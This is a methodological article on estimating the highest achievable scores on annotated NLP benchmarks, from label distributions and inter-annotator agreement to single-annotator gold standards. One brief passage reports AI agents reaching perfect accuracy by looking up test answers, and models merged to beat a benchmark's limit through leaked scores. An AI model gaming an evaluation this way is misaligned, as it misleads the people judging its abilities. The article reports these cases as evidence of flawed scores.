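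### Estimating the ceiling from real labels

Researchers have to estimate label distributions. The obvious method is to collect several independent labels per item, take the share of the most common label, and average these shares across items. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method for tasks with two categories, in the equivalent form of averaging the smaller share to get the Bayes error. The method requires neither a trained model nor the items themselves. If each share were exact, an estimate from 1,000 items would be within about 2.1 points of the true value with a probability of at least 95%.

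With only a few annotators, the estimated shares are far from exact. If three annotators label an item whose true split is 50/50, all three agree a quarter of the time, and the estimated top share is 1. Otherwise they split two to one, and the estimate is 2/3. The average estimate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75, while the true top share is 0.5. The next table gives the average result of this method for the 70/20/10 collection.

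| Labels per item | Top share, 80/20 item | Top share, 50/50 item | Estimated ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.840 | 0.750 | 0.943 |
| 5 | 0.814 | 0.688 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.801 | 0.623 | 0.923 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.540 | 0.914 |
| True value | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.910 |

With three labels per item, a developer whose system had reached the true ceiling would think it could still gain 3.3 points. With one label per item, the method always gives a ceiling of 1, however much the annotators disagree.

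Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that with two categories, using only a few labels per item never makes the Bayes error look too large on average. They also showed that with $m$ labels per item, the underestimate shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$ for items with a clear majority but only as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for items near 50/50. The table is consistent with this, since going from three labels to ten removes nearly all the error on the 80/20 item but only about half of it on the 50/50 item. The items that lower the ceiling most therefore need the most annotators.

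Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 entailment items on which five earlier annotators had split three to two. In one item, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the question is whether it follows that the person "is falling to safety". Three of the original five said yes, and the new annotators split exactly 50/50. In another, a woman on a bench wears headphones. Three of the original five said it follows that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that this may or may not be true. The share of annotators who chose the most common label was 0.6 for both items among the original five, but 0.50 and 0.93 among the new 100.

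The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the items from one source dataset and 32% of those from the other. Nie and colleagues had picked contested items, so the changes affect only about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

Careless labels distort the estimate in the opposite direction, because mistakes look like disagreement. Nie and colleagues screened applicants with five easy items, and about 40% of those applying for the entailment task failed. They kept testing the rest on items with a near-unanimous answer, and the workers who remained still got only about 92% of these right. If workers made mistakes at the same rate on the unanimous items in the 70/20/10 collection, the most common label's share on those items would appear to be 0.92, and the estimated ceiling would fall from 0.91 to about 0.85.

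### When the labels come from a different process

The labels used to estimate the ceiling also have to come from the same process as the gold standard. Ishida and colleagues found this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of animals and vehicles. Its makers labeled the images with the search terms that had found them, and people only removed the errors. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, about 50 people per image chose a category from the tiny picture alone, which is harder. The Bayes error that Ishida and colleagues estimated from these later labels was higher than the actual error rate of a strong image-recognition network, which should be impossible. When they drew the test labels from the later set as well, the network's error rose to the estimate or slightly above it. The network's error had been lower than the estimate because the original test labels were easier to predict than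 the labels used for the estimate.

Ushio and colleagues have a remedy for two-category tasks. It needs a rough share for every item, such as the average of the later labels, and one gold label per item from the original process. The steps are:

1. Sort the items by their rough shares.
2. Replace the rough shares with new ones that never decrease along that order and come as close as possible, in squared error, to the gold labels (0 or 1).
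3. Average the smaller of each new share and its complement to get the Bayes error.

For example, if the gold label is positive for 95% of the items with rough shares near 0.7, their new share will be about 0.95. This technique is called isotonic calibration. Ushio and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of items grows, as long as the rough shares put the items in the right order. The shares don't have to be exact, but the order will be wrong if, for instance, the later annotators find one kind of item unusually confusing.

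Calibrated shares can still give the wrong ceiling. Shares are calibrated if 70% of the items with a share of 0.7 are positive, and likewise for every other value. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two perfectly distinct categories of equal size in which every item receives a share of 0.5. Half of the items are positive, so the shares are calibrated, but the estimated ceiling is 0.5 and the true one is 1.

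The true Bayes error of real data is unknown, so Ushio and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random ones, which changes the Bayes error by a calculable amount. They then compared how well ten calibration methods tracked the change. Isotonic calibration came second on each of the three parts of Nie and colleagues' data. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) extends the approach to two other scores for two-category tasks: the balanced error rate, which gives both categories equal weight, and AUC, which measures how well a system ranks positive items above negative ones. Ushio and colleagues leave tasks with more than two categories to future work.

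### When there is only one label per item

Many benchmarks have only one label per item. The ceiling can still be estimated by comparing similar items, since a label is presumably hard to predict if very similar items have different labels. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in *ProbabilityBench* on simulated tasks, such as predicting from a short memo whether a company will default. They had written the rules that generate the outcomes, so they could calculate the exact Bayes error, the lowest error rate any system could achieve. The estimated ranges often lay entirely above it, even with 4,000 items. When an item has few close neighbours, these methods count real differences between items as uncertainty, so the estimated ceiling is too low.

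Relabelling a sample is a more direct way to estimate the ceiling. *TamilEOT* (2026) introduces a dataset for detecting whether a caller speaking Tamil has finished a turn. A listener checked 197 clips and found the existing labels right for 99.3% of those where the two recorded sources of evidence agreed and 93.5% of those where they disagreed. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the test set gives a ceiling of 97.1%. The best model scored 86.13%, so the labels weren't what limited its score. But a single listener can find mistakes without showing how many other careful listeners would hear a clip differently, and three of this listener's own verdicts turned out to be wrong. The 97.1% accounts only for labelling errors, and a ceiling that also allowed for real differences of judgement could be lower.

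### Ceilings for emotion labels

Inoshita's study shows how much the result can depend on the method. Its main dataset is GoEmotions, which has 57,828 texts. An average of only 3.41 annotators labelled each text, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Inoshita grouped these labels into seven broad classes and, separately, into four.

Besides the average top share, Inoshita calculates a bound from Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. The bound uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the labels are. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone agrees and 1 bit for an even split between two labels. For an item with entropy $H$ and $K$ possible labels, any predictor's error rate $e$ must satisfy

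$$H \le h(e) + e\,\log_2(K-1)$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability $e$. The right-hand side adds up the uncertainty about whether the prediction is wrong and, if it is, about which of the other $K-1$ labels is the right one. The smallest $e$ that satisfies the inequality is a floor under the error rate, and one minus that floor is a ceiling on accuracy.

This ceiling is valid but loose. For a 50/50 item in a task with seven labels, the error floor is about 0.15, which gives a ceiling of 0.85 when the true ceiling is 0.5. An item on which 85% of annotators choose one label and the rest scatter evenly over the other six also has an entropy of about 1 bit. Both items get the same floor because the bound depends only on entropy and the number of labels. With two labels, the bound and the exact ceiling coincide. Inoshita therefore uses the average top share as the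 main ceiling and the Fano bound as a cross-check.

Small samples also distort entropy estimates. If seven labels are equally likely, the true entropy is 2.81 bits, but an estimate from three annotators is 1.50 bits too low on average. Inoshita therefore reports a range for the ceiling. The upper end uses the raw label shares, which make the ceiling too high. The lower end uses NSB, a small-sample correction that allows for labels no annotator chose and tends to make the ceiling too low. Where the data included annotator identities, Inoshita also recalculated the raw-share ceiling after removing estimated annotator mistakes.

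| Task | Labels per text | Ceiling, raw shares | Ceiling, NSB | Ceiling, raw shares with estimated mistakes removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion, seven classes (GoEmotions) | 3.41 | 0.742 | 0.609 | 0.803 |
| Emotion, four classes (GoEmotions) | 3.41 | 0.773 | 0.672 | 0.821 |
| Offensive or not (MD-Agreement) | 5 | 0.827 | 0.788 | 0.863 |
| Ironic or not (EPIC) | 4.72 | 0.794 | 0.739 | 0.861 |
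| Emotion present or not (BRIGHTER, English) | 8.52 | 0.884 | 0.851 | no annotator identifiers |

A public classifier reached an accuracy of 0.612 on the seven GoEmotions classes. This is 13 points below the raw-share ceiling, but the NSB ceiling leaves no room for improvement. Inoshita calculates that 38% to 103% of the classifier's error is irreducible, meaning that no system could remove it, depending on the method. The only claim about GoEmotions that held under all the checks is that at least about a third of the classifier's error is irreducible.

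Removing mistakes is the weakest step. In a test on simulated data with about as many labels per text as GoEmotions, the method estimated the rate of noisy labels at 0.375 on average, when the true rate was 0.212. The ceilings in the last column are therefore probably too high, and Inoshita uses them only as upper limits.

A different simulation compared the estimates with a known ceiling of 0.739. With three labels per item, the raw shares gave 0.811 on average and NSB 0.675. The 95% confidence interval around each estimate missed the true value in all 100 simulated datasets. These intervals account for the choice of items but not for the method's bias, so a narrow interval doesn't show that a ceiling estimated from only three annotators is accurate. Another method, which learns typical patterns of disagreement from the whole collection and uses them to correct each item, was off by only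 0.001, but Inoshita had generated the data from the same family of distributions that this method assumes. On the four-class version of GoEmotions, its estimate fell outside the range between the other two, and Inoshita kept it only as a reference value.

The study gives no ceiling for F1, because the best possible F1 depends on how the labels combine across the whole collection, which can't be determined from a few annotators per text. Inoshita instead gives a reference value based on each label's separate probability. With all the emotions pooled, the classifier's F1 was 0.438, above the reference value of 0.407.

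### What a score above the ceiling can mean

If a system scores above an estimated ceiling, the estimate is the first thing to doubt, for the reasons above. Even if the estimate is sound, a system can exceed it in three ways.

Chance is one reason a system can score above the ceiling, which is only an expected score. The actual score depends on which annotator happened to label each item. On 100 items from the 70/20/10 collection, an ideal system would score above its ceiling of 91 about 43% of the time and 95 or more about 7% of the time. On 1,000 items, the standard deviation is only about 0.75 points, so 95 would be more than five standard deviations above the ceiling. Rerunning the system doesn't reveal this luck, because the gold labels stay the same. Every system that gives the most common labels benefits from it equally.

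A system can also exceed this limit if the test items were in its training data, because it can memorise the gold labels, including the arbitrary choices on 50/50 items. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026) use this effect in *CapBencher* to detect leaks. They change each question so that several answers are valid, for example by asking for the result plus or minus one, and pick one of the valid answers at random as the gold label. With two equally likely answers, a system that hasn't seen the gold labels can expect at most 50%, and a statistical test shows whether a higher score could be luck. Models they trained on leaked questions and answers scored above the limit.

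Keeping the test set private doesn't fully prevent this. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane repeatedly merged three models, using only the overall score on a mathematics test with a 50% limit to choose each next merger. The three models scored between 39.9% and 41.0% on their own, and the final merged model scored 56.5%.

Dai and colleagues found the same pattern with AI agents that had access to the test answers. The agents could reach perfect accuracy, often by looking up the answers, but the same predictions were below the ceiling again when scored against the exact probabilities instead of the recorded outcomes.

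Finally, a system may score higher because it has learned an annotator's habits. The ceiling of 0.91 applies only to a system with no information about who labelled an item. Suppose one person labelled the whole 70/20/10 collection, including the training data, and always settled the 50/50 items in the same recognisable way. A system that learned this habit, but nothing about the person's choices on the 80/20 items, would have an expected score of 0.7 + 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.96 without understanding the texts any better than a system at 0.91.

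Evidence that systems learn such habits comes mainly from datasets whose annotators also wrote the items. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reports that models did better on all three datasets tested when their input included the annotator's identity. When the test items came from people who had written none of the training items, accuracy on the question-answering dataset OpenBookQA fell by up to 23 points. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half the cases, by up to 10 points on one and 5 on the other. Annotators' habits show more in items they write than in items they only label, so these figures probably overstate the effect for ordinary labelling.

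*You Are What You Annotate* (2023) found a much smaller problem. It trained models that include a representation of each annotator on labels from 70% of the annotators and tested them on labels from the other 30%. Accuracy barely fell on most of the datasets with many annotators, though one version of the model did much worse on sentiment. No single person's habits can raise the score much when many people share the labelling, but they can when one person labels the whole benchmark.

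New labels can help tell these explanations apart. If new annotators label the same test items, any advantage that comes from luck, memorised answers or one person's habits should disappear. If the original annotator labels new items, a system that has learned that person's habits will keep its advantage, while one that has memorised the old answers will lose it.

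## Whether agreement between annotators sets that limit

Estimating a ceiling from label distributions requires many labels per item, which few benchmarks have. Researchers often have two people label the same sample instead, and treat their agreement rate as the highest score to expect from a system. This rate usually underestimates the ceiling.

### The argument and its history

The reasoning behind the shortcut has three premises.

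1. People are the only measure of the right answer, since nothing else settles what a word means in a sentence.
2. People agree with each other only some of the time, say 75%.
3. No system can match a person better than another person does.

It follows that no system can score above 75%. Kilgarriff (1999) is more cautious in *95% Replicability for Manual Word Sense Tagging*. He writes that if people agree x% of the time, a claim that a program does better is "hard to interpret", so x% is the most the program can meaningfully achieve.

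Kilgarriff was summarising *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* (Gale, Church and Yarowsky, 1992). The three had built two programs that choose a word's sense and wanted to know how good 92% accuracy was. Their lower bound was the accuracy of a program that ignores context and always picks the word's most common sense, which is about 75% on words with several senses. For the upper bound, they assumed that the reliability of human judges is the main limit on how well anyone can measure performance.

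The obvious figure for that reliability came from an experiment by Julia Jorgensen, in which nine people sorted sentences on filing cards by the sense of a noun. Their average agreement was 68%. As an upper bound, this would fall below the lower bound of 75%, leaving no room to show that any program is good. Gale and colleagues therefore switched to an easier task. Five judges saw pairs of lines from an encyclopedia that contained the same word, and decided only whether the word had the same sense in both. This gave an upper bound of 96.8%.

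That figure is how often a judge sided with the majority, not how often two judges agreed with each other. It equals the average share of the most common answer, which is the raw-share estimate of the ceiling. The judges' individual totals imply that two of them agreed with each other on between 93.7% and 94.4% of the pairs, depending on how often two dissents fell on the same pair. Later writers cite the paper for agreement as the upper bound, but the number it used was higher than agreement.

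In one paragraph of their handbook chapter *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, Resnik and Lin (2010) go from a limit on measurement to a limit on systems. They first quote Gale and colleagues on our ability to measure performance. They then ask whether a program could really match human WordNet labels 95% of the time if the human labellers match each other only 75% of the time, and conclude that this is why people generally view human agreement as the upper bound on automatic performance. These are different claims, because a limit on measurement may hide small differences between good systems without keeping their scores below the agreement rate.

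Resnik and Lin also describe chance-corrected agreement as the usual way to define upper bounds. This makes the comparison between the system and the upper bound worse if the system's score is an accuracy. In their example, two annotators choose between two senses of "bank" by flipping a coin. The annotators' kappa is 0, but any system would match either of them half the time.

Navigli (2006), in *Meaningful Clustering of Senses Helps Boost Word Sense Disambiguation Performance*, took about 70% as a credible upper bound for WordNet's fine senses, because two annotation projects had reported agreement of 72.5% and 67.3%. He added that it would be unclear how to interpret a system that exceeded this bound. The best system in his comparison scored 65.2%. By 2020 the commonly cited limit was 80%, and Bevilacqua and Navigli (2020), in *Breaking Through the 80% Glass Ceiling*, reported the first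 system to pass it on the combined standard English test sets. A later survey by Bevilacqua, Pasini and colleagues still describes the 80% limit as set by agreement between annotators. In the 2026 study by Philippov and colleagues, three AI models scored about 95% on a standard test set with the same fine senses, though they may have memorised some of the answers, which have been public for years.

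Lecture slides by Titov for a 2024 course at the University of Edinburgh still present the agreement rate as an upper bound, or "human ceiling", on accuracy. James calls this a long-held assumption and says that using language models as evaluators now challenges it.

### Why a system can match people better than they match each other

Suppose again that the gold label for each item is the decision of one randomly chosen annotator. If a second annotator labels the item independently, both choose label $y$ with probability $p_i(y)^2$. Pairwise agreement over the whole collection is therefore

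$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y p_i(y)^2$$

Write $M_i$ for the top share on item $i$. Every $p_i(y)$ is at most $M_i$, so

$$\sum_y p_i(y)\,p_i(y) \;\le\; M_i \sum_y p_i(y) = M_i$$

The average of $M_i$ is the ceiling $C$, so agreement is never above the ceiling. The two are equal only if, on every item, annotators are unanimous or split evenly.

The second annotator's labels are one of the many outputs that a system could produce. Agreement is the average score of the outputs that annotators produce, while the ceiling is the score of the best possible output, so agreement can't be higher than the ceiling. On an item that splits people 80/20, for example, an annotator is sometimes in the minority, but a good system can always choose the majority label. The argument also applies to F1.

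| | Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One item split 80/20 | 0.680 | 0.800 |
| One item split 50/50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The 70/20/10 collection (accuracy) | 0.886 | 0.910 |
| The text with 160 stretches (F1) | 0.885 | 0.897 |

In the last row, each annotator marks 130 stretches on average. Two annotators both mark the 100 sure ones and, on average, a quarter (15) of the 60 doubtful ones, so their F1 is 2 × 115 / 260.

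With two labels, the ceiling is at most 12.5 points above agreement. The gap reaches that maximum when every item splits 75/25, which gives 62.5% agreement and a 75% ceiling. With many labels, the gap can approach 25 points. If half the annotators choose one label and the other half spread their choices so widely that hardly any two of them match, agreement is close to 25% and the ceiling is 50%.

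The agreement on an item is also at least the square of its top share, because that square is one of the terms in the sum. Averaging over items gives a range:

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \sqrt{A}$$

For the 70/20/10 collection, the range is 0.886 to 0.941, which contains the true ceiling of 0.91. Navigli's 70% becomes a range of 70% to 84%, assuming the gold standard consists of single annotators' decisions. An adjudicated gold standard can have a higher ceiling.

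Two independent labels per item are enough to estimate pairwise agreement $A$ without bias. A developer with only two annotators therefore can't calculate the ceiling exactly, but can use $A$ to set lower and upper bounds on it.

All this depends on annotators working independently. Resnik and Lin note that someone reviewing a colleague's labels is likely to give the colleague the benefit of the doubt in grey areas. Agreement measured that way can exceed the true ceiling, and so can agreement between people who correct the same machine output.

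### Published systems that scored above agreement

Boguslav and Cohen searched the literature for papers asserting that agreement is an upper bound, and separately hired a literature search service to do the same. Both searches found the claim easily, and Boguslav and Cohen quote six papers that make it, but neither search found an authoritative source for it. They add that none of the papers asserting the claim cites a source. That isn't quite right, since Resnik and Lin quote Gale and colleagues in support, but Gale and colleagues had only assumed it without evidence.

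The search service then looked for counterexamples, starting with about 100 papers that mentioned agreement and F1 close together. It dropped those in which agreement was higher than the system's score or which didn't discuss the relation between the two. Six papers remained, four of them biomedical, with 20 systems that had scored above agreement. In one of the biomedical papers, on a 2015 competition to extract timelines from clinical notes, many systems scored at or above the agreement between the two annotators. A few also beat the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator, which is a more demanding comparison because the adjudicator's labels generally become the gold standard.

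| Systems | Median agreement | Median score | Median difference | Rank correlation of agreement and score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above agreement | 0.750 | 0.836 | +0.079 | 0.807 |
| Below agreement | 0.765 | 0.587 | −0.166 | 0.653 |
| All | 0.750 | 0.638 | −0.138 | 0.513 |

Boguslav and Cohen argue from the correlations that the counterexamples aren't just noise, because random results wouldn't show a pattern.

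This step is weak because they had sorted the systems by which number was larger, and sorting alone creates a correlation. Among pairs of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1, those whose second number is larger have a rank correlation of about 0.47. The figure for all systems together is probably the fairest of the three.

The study also can't show how often systems beat agreement, because the service kept only papers in which at least one system had. Some of the comparisons also mix scales. One of the six papers, on detecting lies in courtroom recordings, reports kappas between annotators of only 0.01 to 0.20, which a system's score will easily beat if it isn't corrected for chance. Still, one sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no system can beat agreement, and the clinical timelines look like one.

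More recent examples are easy to find, though the margins tend to be small. In *Who Annotates in NLP* (2026), a study of how NLP papers describe their annotators, people gave the same label 79.2% of the time, and the best language model matched the human labels 79.9% of the time. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 92.6% agreement among three experts and 95.7% between the experts and a model. Those experts seem to have judged the model's own annotations, which could have raised the second figure.

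In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.17, which the study describes as a cap on everything else. Yet five language models reached kappas of 0.17 to 0.26 with a professional annotation team, so none fell below the supposed cap. Low agreement does limit measurement here, as Gale and colleagues originally said. With labels this unreliable, a model's kappa of 0.26 is poor evidence that it is better than a model at 0.21.

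### Simulated annotators

Published systems differ in too many ways to show why some score higher than annotator agreement and others don't. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, therefore simulated annotation, training and testing. Each item is a single number $x$, drawn from a bell curve centered on 0. Two annotators independently label it positive with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, so they nearly always agree when $x$ is far from 0 and label almost at random when it is near 0. Both label the same 100 test items, and each labels half of the 1,000 training items. A logistic regression model is trained on the training labels and then labels the test items.

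Over 100 runs, the model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other averaged only 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16. The formulas above predict nearly the same result, with 67.5% accuracy for the best possible system and 58.7% pairwise agreement. The two simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could equally be one person labelling the test items twice, which means that intra-annotator agreement doesn't set a ceiling on model scores either.

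The second simulation varies four things, with 400 runs for each of the 54 combinations:

- The annotators can have different thresholds, so that one says "positive" more readily than the other.
- They can be more or less consistent in applying their own rule.
- They can use a second cue that the model never sees, with a weight of 0, 0.25 or 0.5 relative to the first cue.
- The model can always give its most probable label, or it can choose at random according to its probabilities, as the annotators do.

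The model scored higher than the agreement between annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations. Its lead grew when the annotators had different thresholds. If one annotator is lenient and the other strict, the model learns a compromise that is closer to each annotator than they are to each other. The model also scored higher in the setting that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between annotators, slightly different thresholds and a mildly important missing cue.

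The annotators outperformed the model in the other eight cases. In all eight, the model lacked a cue that the annotators used, and in seven it also chose labels at random. In the eighth, the model gave its most probable label, but the annotators had identical thresholds, judged very consistently, and gave the missing cue the highest weight tested.

The count of 46 out of 54 is weak evidence about real systems, because Richie and colleagues deliberately chose missing-cue weights that would produce both outcomes. With a heavier weight, the annotators would have won more often. The simulation does show that a system can produce the best output only if it has the information that the annotators had. A system can score far below agreement if it gets one sentence from a news article that the annotators read in full, or if it can't interpret what it reads. The medians for all systems in Boguslav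 and Cohen's table suggest that this was normal for decades, and Richie and colleagues think it's one reason people came to see agreement as a ceiling.

The mistake has affected decisions about when to build new benchmarks. Richie and colleagues cite SimLex-999, a 2015 word-similarity benchmark whose creators collected new labels partly because systems had reached the agreement rate on older benchmarks. If agreement isn't the ceiling, systems may still have had room to improve on those older benchmarks.

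### What agreement does predict

Agreement between annotators correlates with model scores even though it doesn't limit them. In the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, the correlation was 0.48, although every run used the same rule and differed only by chance. When an annotator happens to give the more probable label on many items, that annotator agrees more often with both the model and the other annotator.

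Across tasks, annotator agreement and model performance rise together for a simpler reason, which is that clear items are easy for everyone. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The three, all doctoral students, labelled the texts independently, and 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers followed the same instructions. Models agreed with the students more on the studies where the students agreed more with each other. The models also disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that divided the students. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among people and between people and models.

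Except for one older, weaker model, the language models matched the students about as often as the students matched each other. Those models may still have room to improve, because the tasks had two labels each and the ceiling could therefore be up to 12.5 points higher than the agreement rate, which the traditional view treats as the limit. The researchers wrote the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, so the wording may have suited the models slightly.

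### Matching the labels and being right

The discussion so far is about how well a system matches human labels. When a question has a true answer, that is different from how often the system is right. If the gold labels are right for 90 items out of 100, a system that is always right scores 90, while one that reproduces every gold label, including the mistakes, scores 100.

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) worked out when human labels can show that a system is more accurate than people, even though nobody knows the true answers.

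1. Put an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If one annotator being right makes it no less likely that another is right, then the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. The average accuracy of a large group of annotators is therefore at most the square root of their average agreement. If they agree 81% of the time, they are right at most 90% of the time.
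2. Put a lower limit on the system's accuracy. Assume that where the pooled human label is wrong, the system gives the true answer at least as often as it gives that same wrong one. Then the credit it wrongly gets for matching mistakes is no larger than the credit it loses for being right when the label is wrong, and its score against the pooled labels doesn't exceed its true accuracy.
3. Compare the two. If the system's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the system is more accurate than the average annotator.

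Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions on images with known answers, such as which colour was most common among 20 to 40 shapes. Ten crowdworkers labelled 100 images for each of two tasks, and the assumptions held. They then applied the method to published results on SST, a sentiment benchmark with a two-class and a five-class version, and SNLI, a large entailment benchmark. Their limit on annotator accuracy is the square root of the pairwise agreement.

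| Benchmark | Pairwise agreement (%) | Upper limit on average annotator's accuracy (%) | Best system's score against pooled labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST, two classes | 88 | 93.9 | 97.1 |
| SST, five classes | 44 | 66.0 | 59.1 |
| SNLI | 77 | 87.9 | 91.9 |

The best system scored well above pairwise agreement on all three, but passed the limit on annotator accuracy on only two. Xu and colleagues calculate more than 99.9% confidence for the SNLI result, which rests on 10,000 items. For two-class sentiment, with 1,821 items, their two methods give only 47% and 62%.

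These confidence figures account for the limited number of items, but they are valid only if the assumptions hold. The assumption about the system is the doubtful one. The image systems in the test were trained on generated pictures, so they had no reason to share the crowdworkers' mistakes. A language system trained on thousands of human labels may well share them, and it could give the wrong label more often than the right one where people tend to make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of items with known answers.

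For entailment, it's unclear what those known answers would be. On the SNLI item where 100 people split 50/50 over whether the parachutist "is falling to safety", neither answer is a mistake that a more accurate system would avoid.

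## Gold standards made by a single annotator

In a single-annotator gold standard, each item is labelled by only one person. If one person had labelled the parachutist item, the gold standard would contain that person's answer and would not show that half of all readers prefer the other one. A system that reads the text differently loses points because of the annotator's mistakes and habits, while a system trained on the same annotator's labels can gain points by learning those habits.

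### Slips, habits and what a system can learn

The more consistent an annotator is, the more a system can gain by learning that annotator's preferences. Suppose that annotators overall include the title in "Dr. Ruth Halloran" half the time. If half of them always include it and the other half never do, a system that has learned which kind of annotator made the gold standard gets every title right. If each annotator chooses at random each time, the system gets about half of them right, whatever it knows about the annotator.

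Let $q_{a,i}(y)$ be the probability that annotator $a$ gives label $y$ to item $i$. The highest accuracy that a system can expect against this person's labels, if it knows everything predictable about them, is

$$C_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_y\, q_{a,i}(y)$$

Averaged over annotators, $C_a$ is never below the ordinary ceiling $C$, because choosing the best label for each annotator separately can't do worse than choosing one label for all. The difference is what a system can gain by learning the annotators' habits. Random slips lower both ceilings because no system can predict them.

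Self-agreement gives a rough estimate of $C_a$. If people don't remember their first answers, the inequality that linked agreement between two people to $C$ also applies to one person labelling twice, so $C_a$ lies between the self-agreement rate and its square root. On the disputed items in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, self-agreement was 74.2% and agreement between two people was 66.7%. The ceiling is therefore 74% to 86% for a system that has learned the annotator's habits and 67% to 82% for one that hasn't. These ranges overlap, so the gain from learning the habits could be large or close to zero.

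### NLPContributionGraph: one annotator, three levels

SemEval is a series of competitions in which teams build systems for the same language task. D'Souza, Auer and Pedersen (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 11*, describe one in which systems had to extract the contributions of NLP research papers. The output was meant for the Open Research Knowledge Graph, an online database for comparing papers without reading each one in full. The dataset, NLPContributionGraph, has labels at three levels:

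1. Sentences that state the paper's contribution.
2. Phrases within those sentences, which are either scientific terms or the words that relate them.
3. Triples, which arrange the phrases as subject, predicate and object. The triples sit under 12 possible headings, such as research problem, model and results, and every article needs at least three headings.

D'Souza and Auer (2021), in *Sentence, Phrase, and Triple Annotations to Build a Knowledge Graph*, give an example from an article on machine translation. The annotator made four triples from a sentence stating that "adding features computed by neural networks consistently improves the performance over the baseline". One triple links the article's contribution to the heading "Results", and another records that neural networks computed the added features. The other two have "Results" as their subject and "improves the performance" as their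 predicate, with "adding features" as the object of one and the comparison with the baseline as the object of the other.

Another careful annotator could have made "adding features" the subject of "improves the performance", since the added features cause the improvement. That choice alone would change both triples about the improvement.

D'Souza and colleagues asked whether an annotation scheme could cover every decision in the task, and found that it could fix only high-level ones, such as where in an article to look. Under the guidelines, annotators look in the title, abstract, introduction and results, plus the first few lines of the methods section if the introduction doesn't describe the method, and mark only sentences that state the contribution directly. Annotators largely decide for themselves what counts as direct and how to divide a sentence into phrases.

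A single annotator, a postdoctoral researcher in computational linguistics, labelled all 442 articles: 50 in a trial set, 237 for training and 155 for testing. The training and trial articles cover 29 research topics and the test articles cover 10, with only one topic in common. Systems therefore couldn't rely much on familiar subject matter in testing, but the test labels came from the same person as the training labels.

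### The annotator's two passes beside the best system

The annotator labelled the 50 trial articles twice, two weeks apart. D'Souza and Auer call the second pass adjudication, although nobody else took part in it. They scored the first pass against the second to get an F1 score for intra-annotator agreement.

*UIUC_BioNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 11* (Liu, Sarol and Kilicoglu, 2021) describes the best system. Its average F1 over the headings and the three levels was 38.28 at the deadline because of an error in the positions of its phrases, so another team officially won the end-to-end round with 47.03. A day later, with the error fixed, the system scored 49.72. The table compares the corrected scores with the annotator's. Its last two columns give the best scores when the organisers supplied part of the gold standard.

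| Level | Annotator's first pass against the second | Best system from plain text | Best system given gold sentences | Best system given gold sentences and phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headings | 79.64 | 72.93 | | |
| Sentences | 67.92 | 57.27 | supplied | supplied |
| Phrases | 41.82 | 46.41 | 78.6 | supplied |
| Triples | 22.31 | 22.28 | 43.44 | 61.29 |

In the triples row, the system appears to have reached the limit set by its annotator. The annotator's score of 22.31 is an average over the five research topics in the trial set. Pooling all the triples instead gives 22.28, which matches the system's score to two decimal places.

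The annotator followed different rules in the two passes, so comparing them mostly shows how much the scheme changed and reveals little about how consistently one person applies it. Between the passes, the annotator reduced 16 headings to 12, started to mark titles as contribution sentences, and split phrases more finely. For example, "models that use extensive sets of handcrafted features" was one phrase in the first pass and three in the second ("models", "use" and the rest). Triples also had to follow the word order of the text in the second pass, which they hadn't done consistently in the first.

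The second pass marked 900 sentences, and the pooled precision and recall imply that the first marked about 905, with about 609 in common. If the first pass had also marked the 50 titles, F1 would have been about 71 instead of 67.4. The change in the title rule therefore explains nearly 4 of the roughly 33 points that the annotator lost on sentences. The change also lowered the phrase and triple scores, because phrases from a sentence that only one pass marked have nothing to match.

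The annotator could also see the first labels while making the second, which pushes agreement up because people tend to keep existing labels. D'Souza and Auer chose this deliberately because they wanted to refine the scheme and thought a blind second pass might not produce consensus in a reasonable time. Nobody knows whether the annotator's self-agreement would have been higher or lower than the published figures under fixed rules and without sight of the earlier labels.

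The texts also differ, since the annotator's scores come from the trial articles and the system's from the test articles. Within the trial set, F1 on triples ranged from 12.0 for articles on relation classification to 34.5 for articles on question answering, so a different mix of topics could easily have changed the average by several points.

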